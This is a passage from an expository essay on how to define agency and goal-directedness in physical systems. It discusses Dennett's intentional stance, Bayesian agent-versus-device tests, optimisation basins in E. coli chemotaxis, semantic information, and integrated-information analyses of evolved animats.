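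The example also doesn't show that the pattern involves beliefs. Spark plugs are interchangeable too, and they have no beliefs. A faulty program that ordered 500 shares by mistake would also have affected the market. It would be better evidence if the broker found another phone when his own was dead, or cancelled the order after hearing bad news about the company.

In another of Dennett's stories, a man phones Mrs Gardner to say that he is coming home early with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. An Earthling who hears only her side of the call predicts that a car will bring two people and a bottle within the hour. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a huge number of physical interactions, including how the car will brake at a junction to avoid a crash. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian. That success is good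 evidence that beliefs and desires correspond to something real, because a few seconds of speech were enough to make the prediction and the exact route didn't matter.

Dennett admits the story is flawed, because a Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs. He adds that beings who theorise and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs, so the Martians can't lack the concept. The argument may hold for Martians, but it wouldn't apply to a machine that calculated particle movements and communicated with nobody.

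In *Real Patterns*, Dennett also argues that finding a predictive pattern of this kind means finding a cause. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Readers' understanding of the sign predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's colour does. This is close to List and Menzies's test for causes.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two ways to explain a system's behaviour. A device responds to its inputs according to a fixed set of reactions, and an agent does what best serves some goal. If the two are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

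P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, it chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. If it is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it takes a shortest route there, apart from occasional errors. Each probability is an average over all the devices or agents of that kind.

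The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (goal fixed) | 64.49 | 92.14 |
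| The same path (goal can change) | 64.49 | 30.30 |

The difference of 6.85 in the first row means the agent explanation makes the behaviour about 940 times as likely as the device explanation does, so the triangle has a 99.9% probability of being an agent. Running in circles is clearly the behaviour of a device. The last two rows cover the same path, which looks like a device's if agents must keep one goal and like an agent's if they can change goals.

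Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, so the method might count it as an agent. But the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas Kenton and colleagues think an agent would.

Orseau and colleagues could reply that "it stays where it is" is an equally simple description of the rock as a device. But their formulas do give odd results in similar cases. Suppose a marble is already rolling to the right and hits a balloon after ten squares:

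- As an agent, it has a 1/4 chance of wanting that balloon. Averaged over all possible error rates, the chance of ten correct moves is 1/11. The product is 1/44.
- As a device, it has a 1/220 chance of moving right in all nine cases where the next square is empty, averaged over all possible reactions. It has a 1/4 chance of moving right when it faces the balloon. The product is 1/880.

The marble therefore has about a 95% probability of being an agent. The probability is this high because the model gives devices no special tendency to keep going in a straight line. A describer who knew about inertia would include that tendency, which could easily reverse the result.

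Orseau and colleagues think the method would favour an agent explanation for a network that plays the board game Go, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a long list of numerical weights. The same seems true of the chess player in Life. But they also see a problem with relying on length alone. A device's description can include a general program for pursuing goals, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program. They suggest counting computing time as well, but then almost everything might look like an agent, because their method doesn't count the time agents spend planning. They therefore propose a handicap for agent explanations. As with Dennett's chess player, the advantage of the agent explanation depends on how we count calculation.

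### Are the goals in the world?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on choices made by whoever describes it. These include where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°C. Any behaviour is also consistent with valuing every outcome equally, since a system that did so would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The paper concludes that these choices are arbitrary, although it suggests that usefulness could guide them.

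*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues more cautiously that thermostats are worth studying as if they were agents, even if they lack something that real agents have. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), argues that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and expresses doubt that agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle.

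Abel and colleagues are right that every behaviour fits some goal, but some goals fit much better than others. If the marble valued every outcome equally, each of its ten moves would have a probability of 1/4, and the whole path would have a probability of about one in a million. If it wanted the balloon, the path's probability would be 1/11. Once we choose which explanations to compare, the behaviour determines how well each one fits. Dennett similarly says that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective".

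Dennett still leaves some freedom in how to describe an agent's beliefs and desires. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well overall, but their predictions differ in some important cases, and each treats their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there might be no further fact about which of them is right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagrees, because he thinks beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain.

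In Life, we could look for such structures, because every cell is visible. In one machine, we might find a group of cells that stores the queen's position and another that lowers the score of any move that would lose the queen. A second machine might only replay a recorded game. Both could make the same moves in that game, and we could predict them equally well by treating each machine as a chess player. But only the first has a part that corresponds to the goal of keeping the queen, and this difference doesn't depend on who describes the machines.

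What the goal is about depends more on the describer. Dennett notes that a thermostat's mechanism could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment, so its internal states are about a boiler only because it is attached to one. As a system gains more connections to the world, fewer alternative interpretations fit its states. The chess player in Life plays against itself and has no connection to anything outside the grid, so we could also interpret its states as a war game with the rules of chess, in which the queen is a general. Under either interpretation the machine protects something whose loss it scores as bad, but whether that thing is a queen or a general depends on us.

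However, a describer can't choose just any reading of the cells. A code book with a separate entry for every board could turn random cells into a brilliant chess game, but the code book would then contain the whole game. Dennett makes the same point about pictures. Someone could send a picture of 900 dots by giving it a name, but names for all the possible pictures would need 900 bits each.

Some goals in Life don't need a code book. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* asks whether someone who controls only a small region of the starting board can make the game reach a chosen state after a certain number of steps. The target is an arrangement of cells, so anyone who knows the rule can check whether the board reaches it.

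## A bacterium seeking food: defining goals over physical states

A target board in Life is a goal stated in terms of cells. Several researchers have tried to define goals for real physical systems in a similar way, by specifying which physical states a system reaches and how it reaches them. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two micrometres long that swims towards food, is a common test case.

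The cell swims by turning several long filaments called flagella. While their motors all turn one way, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" of about a second. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a largely random direction. The cell can't steer. It is also too small to find the food by comparing its two ends, so it compares the present with the recent past:

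1. Food molecules bind to receptors on its surface.
2. More binding makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active. Less of the signal that reverses the motors then reaches them, so the cell tumbles less often.
3. A slower reaction adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors until the enzyme returns to its usual activity. The tags therefore record roughly how much food there was a few seconds ago, and the cell responds to a change in the amount of food, not to a steady level.

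As a result, runs towards the food last longer than runs away from it. Suppose the cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average when the concentration is rising and 1 second when it is falling. One run in each direction takes 2.5 seconds and leaves the cell 10 micrometres closer to the food. At that rate it gets a millimetre closer in about four minutes.

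This account includes receptors, enzymes and motors but no goal. A physical definition of goals has to specify what would make it correct to say that the cell is also seeking food.

### A small target and many starting points

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed such a definition in 2020. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system here is the whole dish, including the cell, the water and the food, because Flint doesn't assume that one part optimises and another is optimised.

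Suppose we divide the dish into 100 squares and put a lasting source of food in one of them. Wherever the cell starts, it tends to end up near that square, and moving it to the far side only delays its arrival. Bursting the cell takes the dish out of the basin, the set of states that tend to lead to this outcome. Billiard balls on a table fail the test, because a small shift in one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails too, since a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one.

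Flint also asks how easily a tiny physical change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot could make it carry a vase to another room, but no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different valley. The bacterium is more like the robot, because changing its signalling so that it tumbled more often when food increased would send it away from the food, even if its flagella and the dish stayed the same. This is good evidence that something in the cell corresponds to the goal, like the part of the chess machine that lowers the score of moves that lose the queen.

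The target set is defined by a coarse description, because "the cell is near the food" is a macrostate. The dish also tends towards other outcomes, such as slightly warmer water and less food. Flint's condition about disturbances rules out warmer water as the target, because the cell does nothing to restore the warmth if someone cools the dish. It doesn't rule out "the food is gone" as easily, because the cell would eat any food that someone added. Physics determines which sets of states the dish reaches and which disturbances it recovers from, but the describer chooses which of those sets to call the target.

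The describer also decides how to measure the size of a set. If the dish is sealed and its laws are reversible, like those of the sealed room, no set of exact states can move into a smaller set. The cell's position converges on the food, but the differences between the starting states remain in the motions of the water and waste molecules. The target is therefore small only if we count just the cell's positions. Flint suggests allowing an outside power source, or judging the system only up to a certain time. An outside power source could help if waste heat also carried those differences out of the dish. A time limit alone would not help, because the number of states stays the same at every moment.

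Counting coarse variables instead of atoms also means that irrelevant variables can inflate the result. Suppose the dish sits on a display with ten lights that always go out within a second, whatever their starting state. Including the lights multiplies the number of starting configurations by 1,024 but leaves the number of final ones unchanged, so the dish appears to be a much more powerful optimiser. Effective information had a similar weakness, since adding irrelevant varieties of state 8 changed the score of the eight-state chain.

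### Information that keeps the cell alive

A definition based on survival needs no separate list of targets. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call information meaningful, or "semantic", if a system needs it to go on existing. They want to avoid taking the goal from a scientist who assigns the system something to maximise, or from natural selection, as in the theory that a small black spot means "fly" to a frog because snapping at such spots helped its ancestors. On that theory, a bacterium that formed by chance, atom for atom like a normal one, would have no meaningful information.

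Their procedure for information that a system has at the start is as follows:

1. Divide the world into a system X and its surroundings Y. Choose a length of time, τ, and a starting distribution, which gives the probability of each state of X together with each state of Y.
2. Choose a measure of how well the system maintains itself, called its viability, V. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of its entropy at the end: V = −H(X at time τ).
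3. Run the system from the actual starting distribution and calculate V.
4. Pair systems with surroundings at random, so that each state of X and of Y is as common as before but neither gives any information about the other. Run the system again. The drop in V is the value of the information.
5. Try partial scrambles. Each one sorts the states of Y into groups and keeps only the information that X has about the group.
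6. Among the scrambles that leave V unchanged, find the one that keeps the fewest bits. That number is the amount of semantic information.

They apply this to a simulated agent on a line of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent knows where the food is and moves towards it, eats if it gets within one location of it, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Its knowledge amounts to log2 5, or 2.32 bits. But if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to tell these locations apart. The best partial scramble treats them as one group and keeps 1 and 5 separate:

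2 × 0.2 × log2(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log2(1/0.6) = 1.37 bits

So about 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are meaningful. After a complete scramble, about a quarter of the agents would miss the food. The food is at one of the ends two-fifths of the time, and three of the five possible beliefs then leave the agent too far away. Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate that the agent's knowledge has a value of 22.1 bits. They also simulate an agent that moves away from where it believes the food is. Its knowledge has a value of −13.7 bits, although it still has 1.37 bits of semantic information.

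Nobody had to choose the coarse-graining that groups the five locations. Once the modeller has specified the dynamics and the measure of survival, the calculation shows which differences in the surroundings matter to the agent. This is the best answer so far to the suspicion that coarse descriptions come only from the person describing the system.

A bacterium keeps gathering information as it swims, so for this case Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, the information that the surroundings give about the system's next state beyond what its present state already gives:

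transfer entropy = I(Y now; X next | X now)

They scramble this flow at every step and leave the starting distribution unchanged. For *E. coli*, this is like connecting the cell's receptors to a different dish. Runs towards and away from the food would then last equally long on average, so the cell would stop drifting towards the food and would be more likely to starve. A partial scramble that preserved only whether the concentration was rising or falling might do much less harm.

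### What the measure of survival leaves open

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of survival, but argue that this measure, unlike most goals a scientist might assign, applies to every physical system, and that a system nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. They also suggest that scientists may be able to derive the measure from the dynamics.

Low entropy is a reasonable proxy for being alive because so few arrangements of atoms are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to one. By their mathematical bound, a cell that has a 90% chance of being alive must have an entropy at least 41 million bits below the maximum. But low entropy doesn't guarantee life. A bacterium frozen solid can have less entropy than a swimming one, so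 information that led cells into ice could count as helping them. The obvious alternative is to measure the probability that the cell is in a living state, but that requires specifying which arrangements of atoms are alive, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call an incredibly challenging problem.

The length of time matters too. *E. coli* can survive for days without food, so scrambling its information about food would hardly affect whether it survived an hour, but might greatly affect whether it survived a month. The starting distribution also matters, because the same cell would gain little from its receptors in a broth with plenty of food everywhere. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, length of time and starting distribution that give the highest score, and using this to detect agents automatically. That would remove some of the scientist's freedom, but they leave open which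 of their measures to maximise.

Survival also isn't always the goal. Pacific salmon find their way back to the stream where they hatched, spawn and die. Information about the route shortens their lives, so it has a negative value on this measure, as it does for the agent that moves away from its food. Yet the salmon looks at least as goal-directed as the bacterium. The measure works better for *E. coli* because what the cell does, eating, also happens to keep it alive.

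### A larger field around the cell

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, start from two features of behaviour, persistence (returning to a path after a disturbance) and plasticity (finding the path from different starting points). Flint's definition uses much the same features, but Babcock and McShea also explain them. They say a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure, a "field", that guides it wherever it goes. Sea turtles, for example, find the beach where they hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field.

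In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) argue that guidance comes from outside, and their main evidence is an experiment on dung beetles. A beetle with a ball of dung has to get away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal the ball, without circling back. It uses light from the sky to keep to a straight line. When researchers put small shields on the beetles' heads to block their view, the beetles lost their way. Babcock and McShea argue that a beetle could not work out its position relative to the pile from its nerves alone, and that a stored sequence of steps would fail after the first stumble.

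For the bacterium, the field is the gradient of food. At the level of atoms, the gradient consists of many molecules at different positions, and no single molecule has a gradient. At a typical laboratory concentration of one micromole per litre, a volume the size of the cell contains about 600 food molecules, and this number fluctuates by about 25. If the concentration doubles over a millimetre, a 20-micrometre run increases the number by only about twelve. The cell can detect this increase only because new molecules keep arriving and its receptors average over them. Babcock and McShea take such cases as a reason to treat the field as more than its parts. However, the gradient supervenes on the positions of the molecules. Physics determines whether there is a gradient at a given scale, and the size of the cell and its receptors determines which range of scales is relevant.

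The field doesn't determine the goal, though. In the same gradient, a cell with reversed signalling would swim away from the food, and a dead cell would drift at random. Babcock and McShea accept that a field is necessary but not sufficient, and that the mechanisms inside a thing determine whether it responds, but they hold that only the field directs. The reversed cell suggests instead that the field supplies information about where the food is, and the cell's signalling determines what the cell does with it. This description fits the shielded beetles equally well, since they lost the information they needed but presumably still had the goal of getting away.

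Babcock and McShea count almost anything as a field if it is physically extended and acts consistently on something inside it, including phone signals, political movements and a person's wants. They respond to the objection that this is too broad by saying that the concept of "mechanism" is just as broad. *Purpose agency and field theory*, the John Templeton Foundation's description of a research grant, acknowledges that field theorists still have work to do on what counts as a directing field.

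They distinguish agency from goal-directedness by whether the field directing the behaviour is inside the thing that moves. On their theory, a swimmer carried out to sea by a current moves in a goal-directed way but is not an agent. A swimmer who heads out to escape noisy children is an agent, because the wants that guide the muscles are inside the swimmer. *E. coli* is an agent to some degree because larger structures inside it control smaller ones, such as its flagella.

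### Agents as makers of models

What makes a physical system an agent might depend less on where it ends up than on how it handles information. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) defines an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting inputs into categories is enough to count as modelling. *E. coli* meets this definition because it responds in the same way to the many arrangements of food molecules that bind the same number of receptors, and the tags on its receptors affect when it next tumbles.

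In this case the cell itself does the coarse-graining, and physics fixes which arrangements it treats alike. Elsewhere, the describer has a choice. Barzegar and colleagues require an agent to have an internal structure, and whether something has one depends on the theory in use. They accept that an atom could be an agent if we treat it as a system of particles, but not if we treat it as a single unit. They also allow that an electron might qualify, because it has both a position and a spin. They answer the complaint that this is too generous by saying that agency comes in levels, with simple sorting at the bottom and the simulation of possible futures near the top. This classification seems reasonable, but its lowest level requires so little that reaching it doesn't tell us much about goals.

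Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues have asked instead when it is consistent to interpret a physical system as reasoning. Their interpretation assigns a belief, meaning a set of probabilities, to each internal state of the system. It is consistent if every input moves the system to a state whose belief is the one Bayes' rule would give. To interpret the system as also making decisions, we add a goal and require each action to be the best one given the belief. Physics determines how inputs change the states, and therefore which interpretations are consistent, but there may be more than one. A rock has at least a trivial one, in which it is already certain about everything relevant. Bayes' rule never changes a belief held with certainty unless something happens that the belief had ruled out. So consistency alone doesn't distinguish the bacterium from the rock, and we need some further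 reason to prefer an interpretation in which the beliefs change.

### A ball and a rock

A ball rolling into a valley and a rock lying in a field show how much each definition lets in.

| Definition | Bacterium | Ball rolling into a valley | Rock lying in a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | Optimising system | Optimising system, but a weak one | No |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | Agent to some degree, over a long enough time | Depends on what counts as the ball's state | Usually not |
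| Babcock and McShea | Goal-directed, and an agent to some degree | Minimally goal-directed | Only if it falls, say down a well |
| Barzegar and colleagues | Agent | Unclear | Unclear |

The valley is literally a basin of attraction, so the ball meets Flint's definition. *Defining optimization* points out that most attempts at a definition would include any system with an attractor, a set of states that other states lead into, although people usually have something more surprising in mind. Flint answers that optimisation comes in degrees. A fence across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. *E. coli* is somewhere in between. It can get round a small obstacle by tumbling but, unlike Romeo when he walks to the gate, it cannot plan a long detour away from its goal.

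By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, the ball can have meaningful information about the valley, even though it doesn't need the valley to survive. Suppose the bottom of the valley is equally likely to be two steps to the ball's left or two steps to its right, and the ball rolls one step downhill at a time. After two steps it is at one end or the other, which is 1 bit of entropy. If we scramble the influence of the slope, the ball moves left or right at random at each step. After two steps it is back where it started half the time and at each end a quarter of the time, which is 1.5 bits. Scrambling raises the entropy and so lowers the viability by half a bit, which means the ball has meaningful information about the valley. This result depends on treating the ball's position as its state. If we record only whether the ball is intact, the information has no value.

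Their own example of a system with little meaningful information is a rock. Swapping rocks between fields at random barely changes how many have crumbled to dust a year later. Again, the result depends on the set-up. Rock salt lasts on the surface mainly in dry places, because rain dissolves it elsewhere. If the rocks include some lumps of salt, swapping them at random moves salt into wet fields, where much of it dissolves. Under the procedure for stored information, a lump of salt would then have meaningful information about the climate, although it never detects the weather or does anything about it. The version for a swimming bacterium avoids this result because it leaves the starting pairs unchanged, but the ball qualifies under that version.

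### Where the cell ends

Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume that the division between system and surroundings stays the same. This is a problem for *E. coli*, which takes in food, expels waste and, in good conditions, can grow and split in two within about twenty minutes. After a day of successful feeding, there may be no single cell that counts as the survivor. An analyst could follow one descendant, follow all of them, or count the original cell as gone, and the value of the information would differ in each case.

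Babcock and McShea's distinction between goal-directedness and agency also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is the cell, the food gradient is an external field. If the system is the dish, the gradient is inside it and guides one of its parts, so by their rule the dish would seem to direct itself. The cell's membrane is a good physical reason to prefer the first boundary, since it limits what can pass in and out. But many things have such a surface, and having one doesn't give them goals.

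The same is true of a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that, once we know their values, makes the states inside and outside independent of each other:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

For the bacterium, the blanket might consist of the states of its membrane, receptors and motors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets in theories of how living things maintain themselves, but a blanket isn't enough for agency. A rock has one too, at least approximately, because heat reaches its core only through its outer layers. The equation also treats the cell and the dish symmetrically, so it doesn't identify which of them is looking for food. Barzegar and colleagues cite a stricter definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in which an agent must define its own individuality, be the active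 source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by some norm. A Markov blanket could help with the first condition, but it doesn't show that the cell maintains the boundary itself, and it doesn't satisfy the other two conditions.

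## Simulated block-catchers: agency measured at two levels

The requirement that an agent define its own individuality is hard to check in a bacterium, because nobody can list every cause at work inside one, but easier to check in a simulated creature with seven parts. Larissa Albantakis has objected to physicists that predicting the next state of the universe doesn't identify the entities in it. She and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have evolved such simulated creatures and looked for the causal border between each creature and its world.

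The simulated creatures, called animats, are three units wide. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a world 16 units wide and 36 units high, while blocks fall one at a time. Each block also drifts one unit sideways at every step, and a block that leaves one side comes back on the other. The animat catches a block if any part of it lands on the animat. In the hardest version of the task, the animat has to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid blocks of sizes 4 and 5.

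The animat has two motors and a sensor at each end, which is on whenever a block is somewhere above it. Up to four hidden elements, each on or off, sit between the sensors and the motors. The animat has to catch blocks of size 3 and 6 and avoid blocks of size 4 and 5. If it stands still, a passing block turns both sensors on together for one step if its size is 3, two steps if it is 4, three if it is 5 and four if it is 6. No single sensor reading is enough to tell these sizes apart, so the animat needs a memory.

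In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) started each run with 100 animats whose elements were unconnected. Each animat's genome specifies its wiring and the rule each element follows. An animat is tested on 128 trials, one for each combination of 16 starting positions, two directions and four block sizes, and its score is the share it gets right. An animat that never moves gets half of them right. Animats with better scores tend to leave more copies, with random mutations, in the next generation. After 60,000 generations, the average score over 50 runs was 79.5%. The best animat, which has three hidden elements, got 125 of the 128 right.

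### Equal scores from different wiring

In an easier version of the task, animats have to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Thirteen of the 50 runs ended with a perfect score. In seven of these, signals run only from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors, except that a hidden element can also send a signal to itself. In the other six, the hidden elements also send signals to each other. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compares one animat of each kind.

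Perfect scorers of both kinds catch every small block and avoid every large one, but they may move differently in doing so. Across all runs and generations, those with feedback between their elements showed 332 different patterns of movement, and those without it showed 44. An observer who took the intentional stance and predicted only catches and misses would be right every time about both kinds, and so couldn't tell them apart.

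Albantakis distinguishes them with integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity is Φ (phi), a measure of how far a system is one thing and not several. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. Set the elements to every possible state, and work out how the present state of each element, or group of elements, limits the system's previous and next states.
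2. Divide the system in two, and replace the signals that cross the division in one direction with noise.
3. Measure how much this changes the limits found in step 1.
4. Repeat for every possible division. Φ is the change made by the division that matters least.

Two elements are enough to show why this differs from effective information. In one network, each element copies its own last state. In another, each copies the other's, like the two-cell brain beside the lamp. Both networks have the maximum of 2 bits of effective information. If coin tosses replace all signals from the first element to the second, the first network is unaffected, because it has no such signals, but the second loses 1 bit. Φ is a more elaborate measure than this loss, but it separates the networks for the same reason. It is zero for the first network, whose elements are unconnected, and above zero for the second.

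The researchers find a system's border by comparing Φ for overlapping sets of elements. The set with the highest Φ is a unit, and its edge is the causal border. The one-way animat has no unit, since Φ is zero for every set of its elements. In the animat with feedback, the two hidden elements form a unit with an average Φ of about 0.1. The sensors and motors are outside the border, because the sensors receive nothing from the other elements and the motors send nothing back.

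### Goals for an observer and goals for the animat

Albantakis uses this difference to separate two senses of "goal". An extrinsic goal is an observer's description of what a system does. "Catch size 1 and avoid size 3" describes both animats perfectly, and the experimenters used that rule to select them. An intrinsic goal would mean something for the system itself. Albantakis argues that it would therefore have to be part of the limits that the system's own parts place on its past and future states.

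Having information about the blocks isn't enough. One existing measure counts the bits of information that an animat's internal state gives about its surroundings, beyond what its sensors give at that moment. Larger animats with ten hidden elements, evolved for a similar task, reached only about 0.6 bits. Albantakis objects that even a higher figure would be extrinsic, because an observer first has to choose which features of the world to count, such as a block's size and direction. She makes a similar point about a neuron that fires whenever a person sees a picture of Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and nothing in those signals means "Jennifer Aniston".

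Her case against inferring agency from behaviour then has five steps:

1. A system can have a goal of its own only if it is a single thing, distinct from its surroundings.
2. The laws of motion apply in the same way to an agent and its surroundings, so they don't supply this distinction.
3. A set of elements is a single thing only if its parts all constrain one another, which means that Φ is above zero.
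4. The two animats do equally well, but only one of them contains such a set.
5. So behaviour that looks goal-directed doesn't establish that there is an agent.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Without it, the experiment supports only what the two chess machines in the Game of Life already suggested, that you can't tell from a system's success at a task what is happening inside it. Only one of those machines had a part that corresponded to the goal of keeping the queen. A one-way animat could also have a part that corresponds to a goal, such as an element that turns on for large blocks and makes the animat retreat. Albantakis would still deny that any unified system has that goal.

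She also does not claim that the animat with feedback has goals of its own. Its two hidden elements can form at most three mechanisms (each element alone and the pair), and she expects intrinsic goals to require an enormous number. She thinks the kind of structure such goals need is still unknown.

A high Φ doesn't imply competence either. Albantakis's talk slides, *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*, list an animat with an average Φ of 1.13, about ten times that of the perfect scorer. It scores 44% on the easier task, which it could match by standing still. At best, then, Φ identifies something that could have a goal, without showing which goal it has, if any.

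### Three elements or 43 gates

In these simulations, a hidden element has a rule but no smaller parts. To compare two levels, the Wisconsin group took an animat with three hidden elements, A, B and C, and implemented it with simpler logic gates. The whole animat has 72 small parts, 43 of which make up A, B and C. The coarser description treats each element as a "black box", including the state of its output gate but leaving out its other gates. Each time step in this description covers several steps of the gates.

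The researchers analysed a moment when A and C were on, B was off, and the animat was moving left. At both levels they looked for irreducible mechanisms, meaning elements or groups whose state carries information that their parts don't carry separately. For example, if A is on, B is certain to be on next, and if B is off, C has a 75% chance of being on next. But when A is on and B is off, both B and C are certain to be on next. This added information is the mechanism's φ, written with a small phi to distinguish it from the Φ of the whole system.

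| | Gates | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts inside the border | 43 | 3 |
| Mechanisms made of one part | 43 | 3 |
| Mechanisms made of several parts | 12 | 2 |
| Average φ of a mechanism | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Φ of the whole | 0.032 | 0.213 |

Φ is almost seven times as high for the elements as for the gates, although the division that matters least, which cuts one connection inside B, is the same in both cases. Among the gates, this cut affects only the two that the connection joins. Among the elements, it also changes how A and C constrain B. The researchers made every cut between gates, even when calculating Φ for the elements. Otherwise, a coarse model could seem more integrated just because a weak connection was hidden inside one of its elements.

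The causal border is in the same place at both levels. It surrounds A, B and C in one description and their 43 gates in the other, and adding or removing a part lowers Φ. So the unit that the theory identifies as a candidate agent can also be found at the level of gates. The unit scores higher in the coarser description, much as in causal emergence, and the researchers take this to mean that it is more autonomous than the set of its gates.

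Aaronson's objection to effective information applies here too. Part of the difference in Φ could come from treating all gate states as equally likely at one level and all element states as equally likely at the other. Using the same physical cuts at both levels doesn't rule this out.

The search was also incomplete, because the group's software couldn't calculate Φ exhaustively for 43 gates and the researchers relied instead on the wiring's division into modules. They acknowledge that a smaller group of gates, or a level between gates and elements, might have a higher Φ. This matters because, under the theory's own exclusion rule, only the unit with the highest Φ counts where candidate units overlap, which avoids counting the same causal power twice. The rule can therefore favour any level, whereas Kim's principle favoured the lowest. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a later work on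 free will, proposes finding the scale at which an agent has the most causal power before asking whether its actions originate inside it.

### What made the animat move left

In her slides, Albantakis gives a working definition of an autonomous agent. The agent must have stable borders that it defines and maintains itself, and at least some of the causes of its actions must lie inside those borders. Applying the second condition requires a way to identify the cause of a particular movement.

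The group measures the strength of a cause, α, by how much more probable an earlier state becomes once we know what followed it. All the possible earlier states start out equally likely. In simplified form:

α = log2 [P(earlier state | what followed) / P(earlier state)]

The animat moves left when its left motor is on and its right motor is off. In the gate model, each motor's output is an AND gate with two inputs. The left gate is on, so both of its inputs must have been on. This raises the probability of that input pattern from 1/4 to 1, so α is log2 4, or 2 bits. The right gate is off, and one of its inputs was off a moment before. Knowing that the gate is off raises the probability of that input state from 1/2 to 2/3, so α is log2 (4/3), or 0.415 bits.

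But moving left is a combination of two motor states. In this analysis, the combination has a cause of its own only if the two states together carry information about the past that they don't carry separately.

| Effect | Cause among the gates | Cause among the elements |
|---|---|---|
| Left motor on | Both of its inputs on: 2.0 bits | First sensor off, A off, C on: 1.30 bits |
| Right motor off | One of its inputs off: 0.415 bits | A off: 0.25 bits |
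| Both together | None | First sensor off, A off, C on: 0.35 bits |

The separate causes are stronger among the gates. The researchers explain that the coarser model averages over the possible states inside each motor, which makes its causal links less certain. The coarser model's advantage appears in the last row. The two output gates share no inputs, so nothing one step earlier explains why the left motor was on while the right one was off. The coarser model contains a cause for this combination, and the researchers conclude that only this level explains "move left" as a single action.

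The result depends partly on the length of each model's time step. One step of the coarser model covers several steps of the gates, so the two columns describe causes from different times. The group also traced the movement's causes, and the causes of those causes, back through the gates. The causes were strongest at the output gates of A, B and C, because many signals pass through those few gates. Someone who knew only the gates could therefore find that these three places mattered most to the movement. The coarser model shows the common source in one step, and the finer model shows it when the causes are traced further back.

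At either level, we can also ask how much of the cause was inside the animat. The coarser cause of moving left includes the first sensor, so that movement was only partly caused from within. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied this in animats that had evolved under different conditions. In one example, the same animat moves right twice. One sensor contributes to the cause only the second time, although its connections to the motors haven't changed.

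Juel and colleagues also disabled a sensor in some populations, which made memory more important. In the successful animats from these populations, hidden elements accounted for more of the direct cause of a movement than in animats with two sensors. A harder task with both sensors didn't have this effect on the direct causes, but hidden elements did matter more when they traced the causes further back. The one-sensor result rests on few cases, since the main analysis uses only the 11 of 50 populations that scored at least 80%.

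### Is Φ the right measure?

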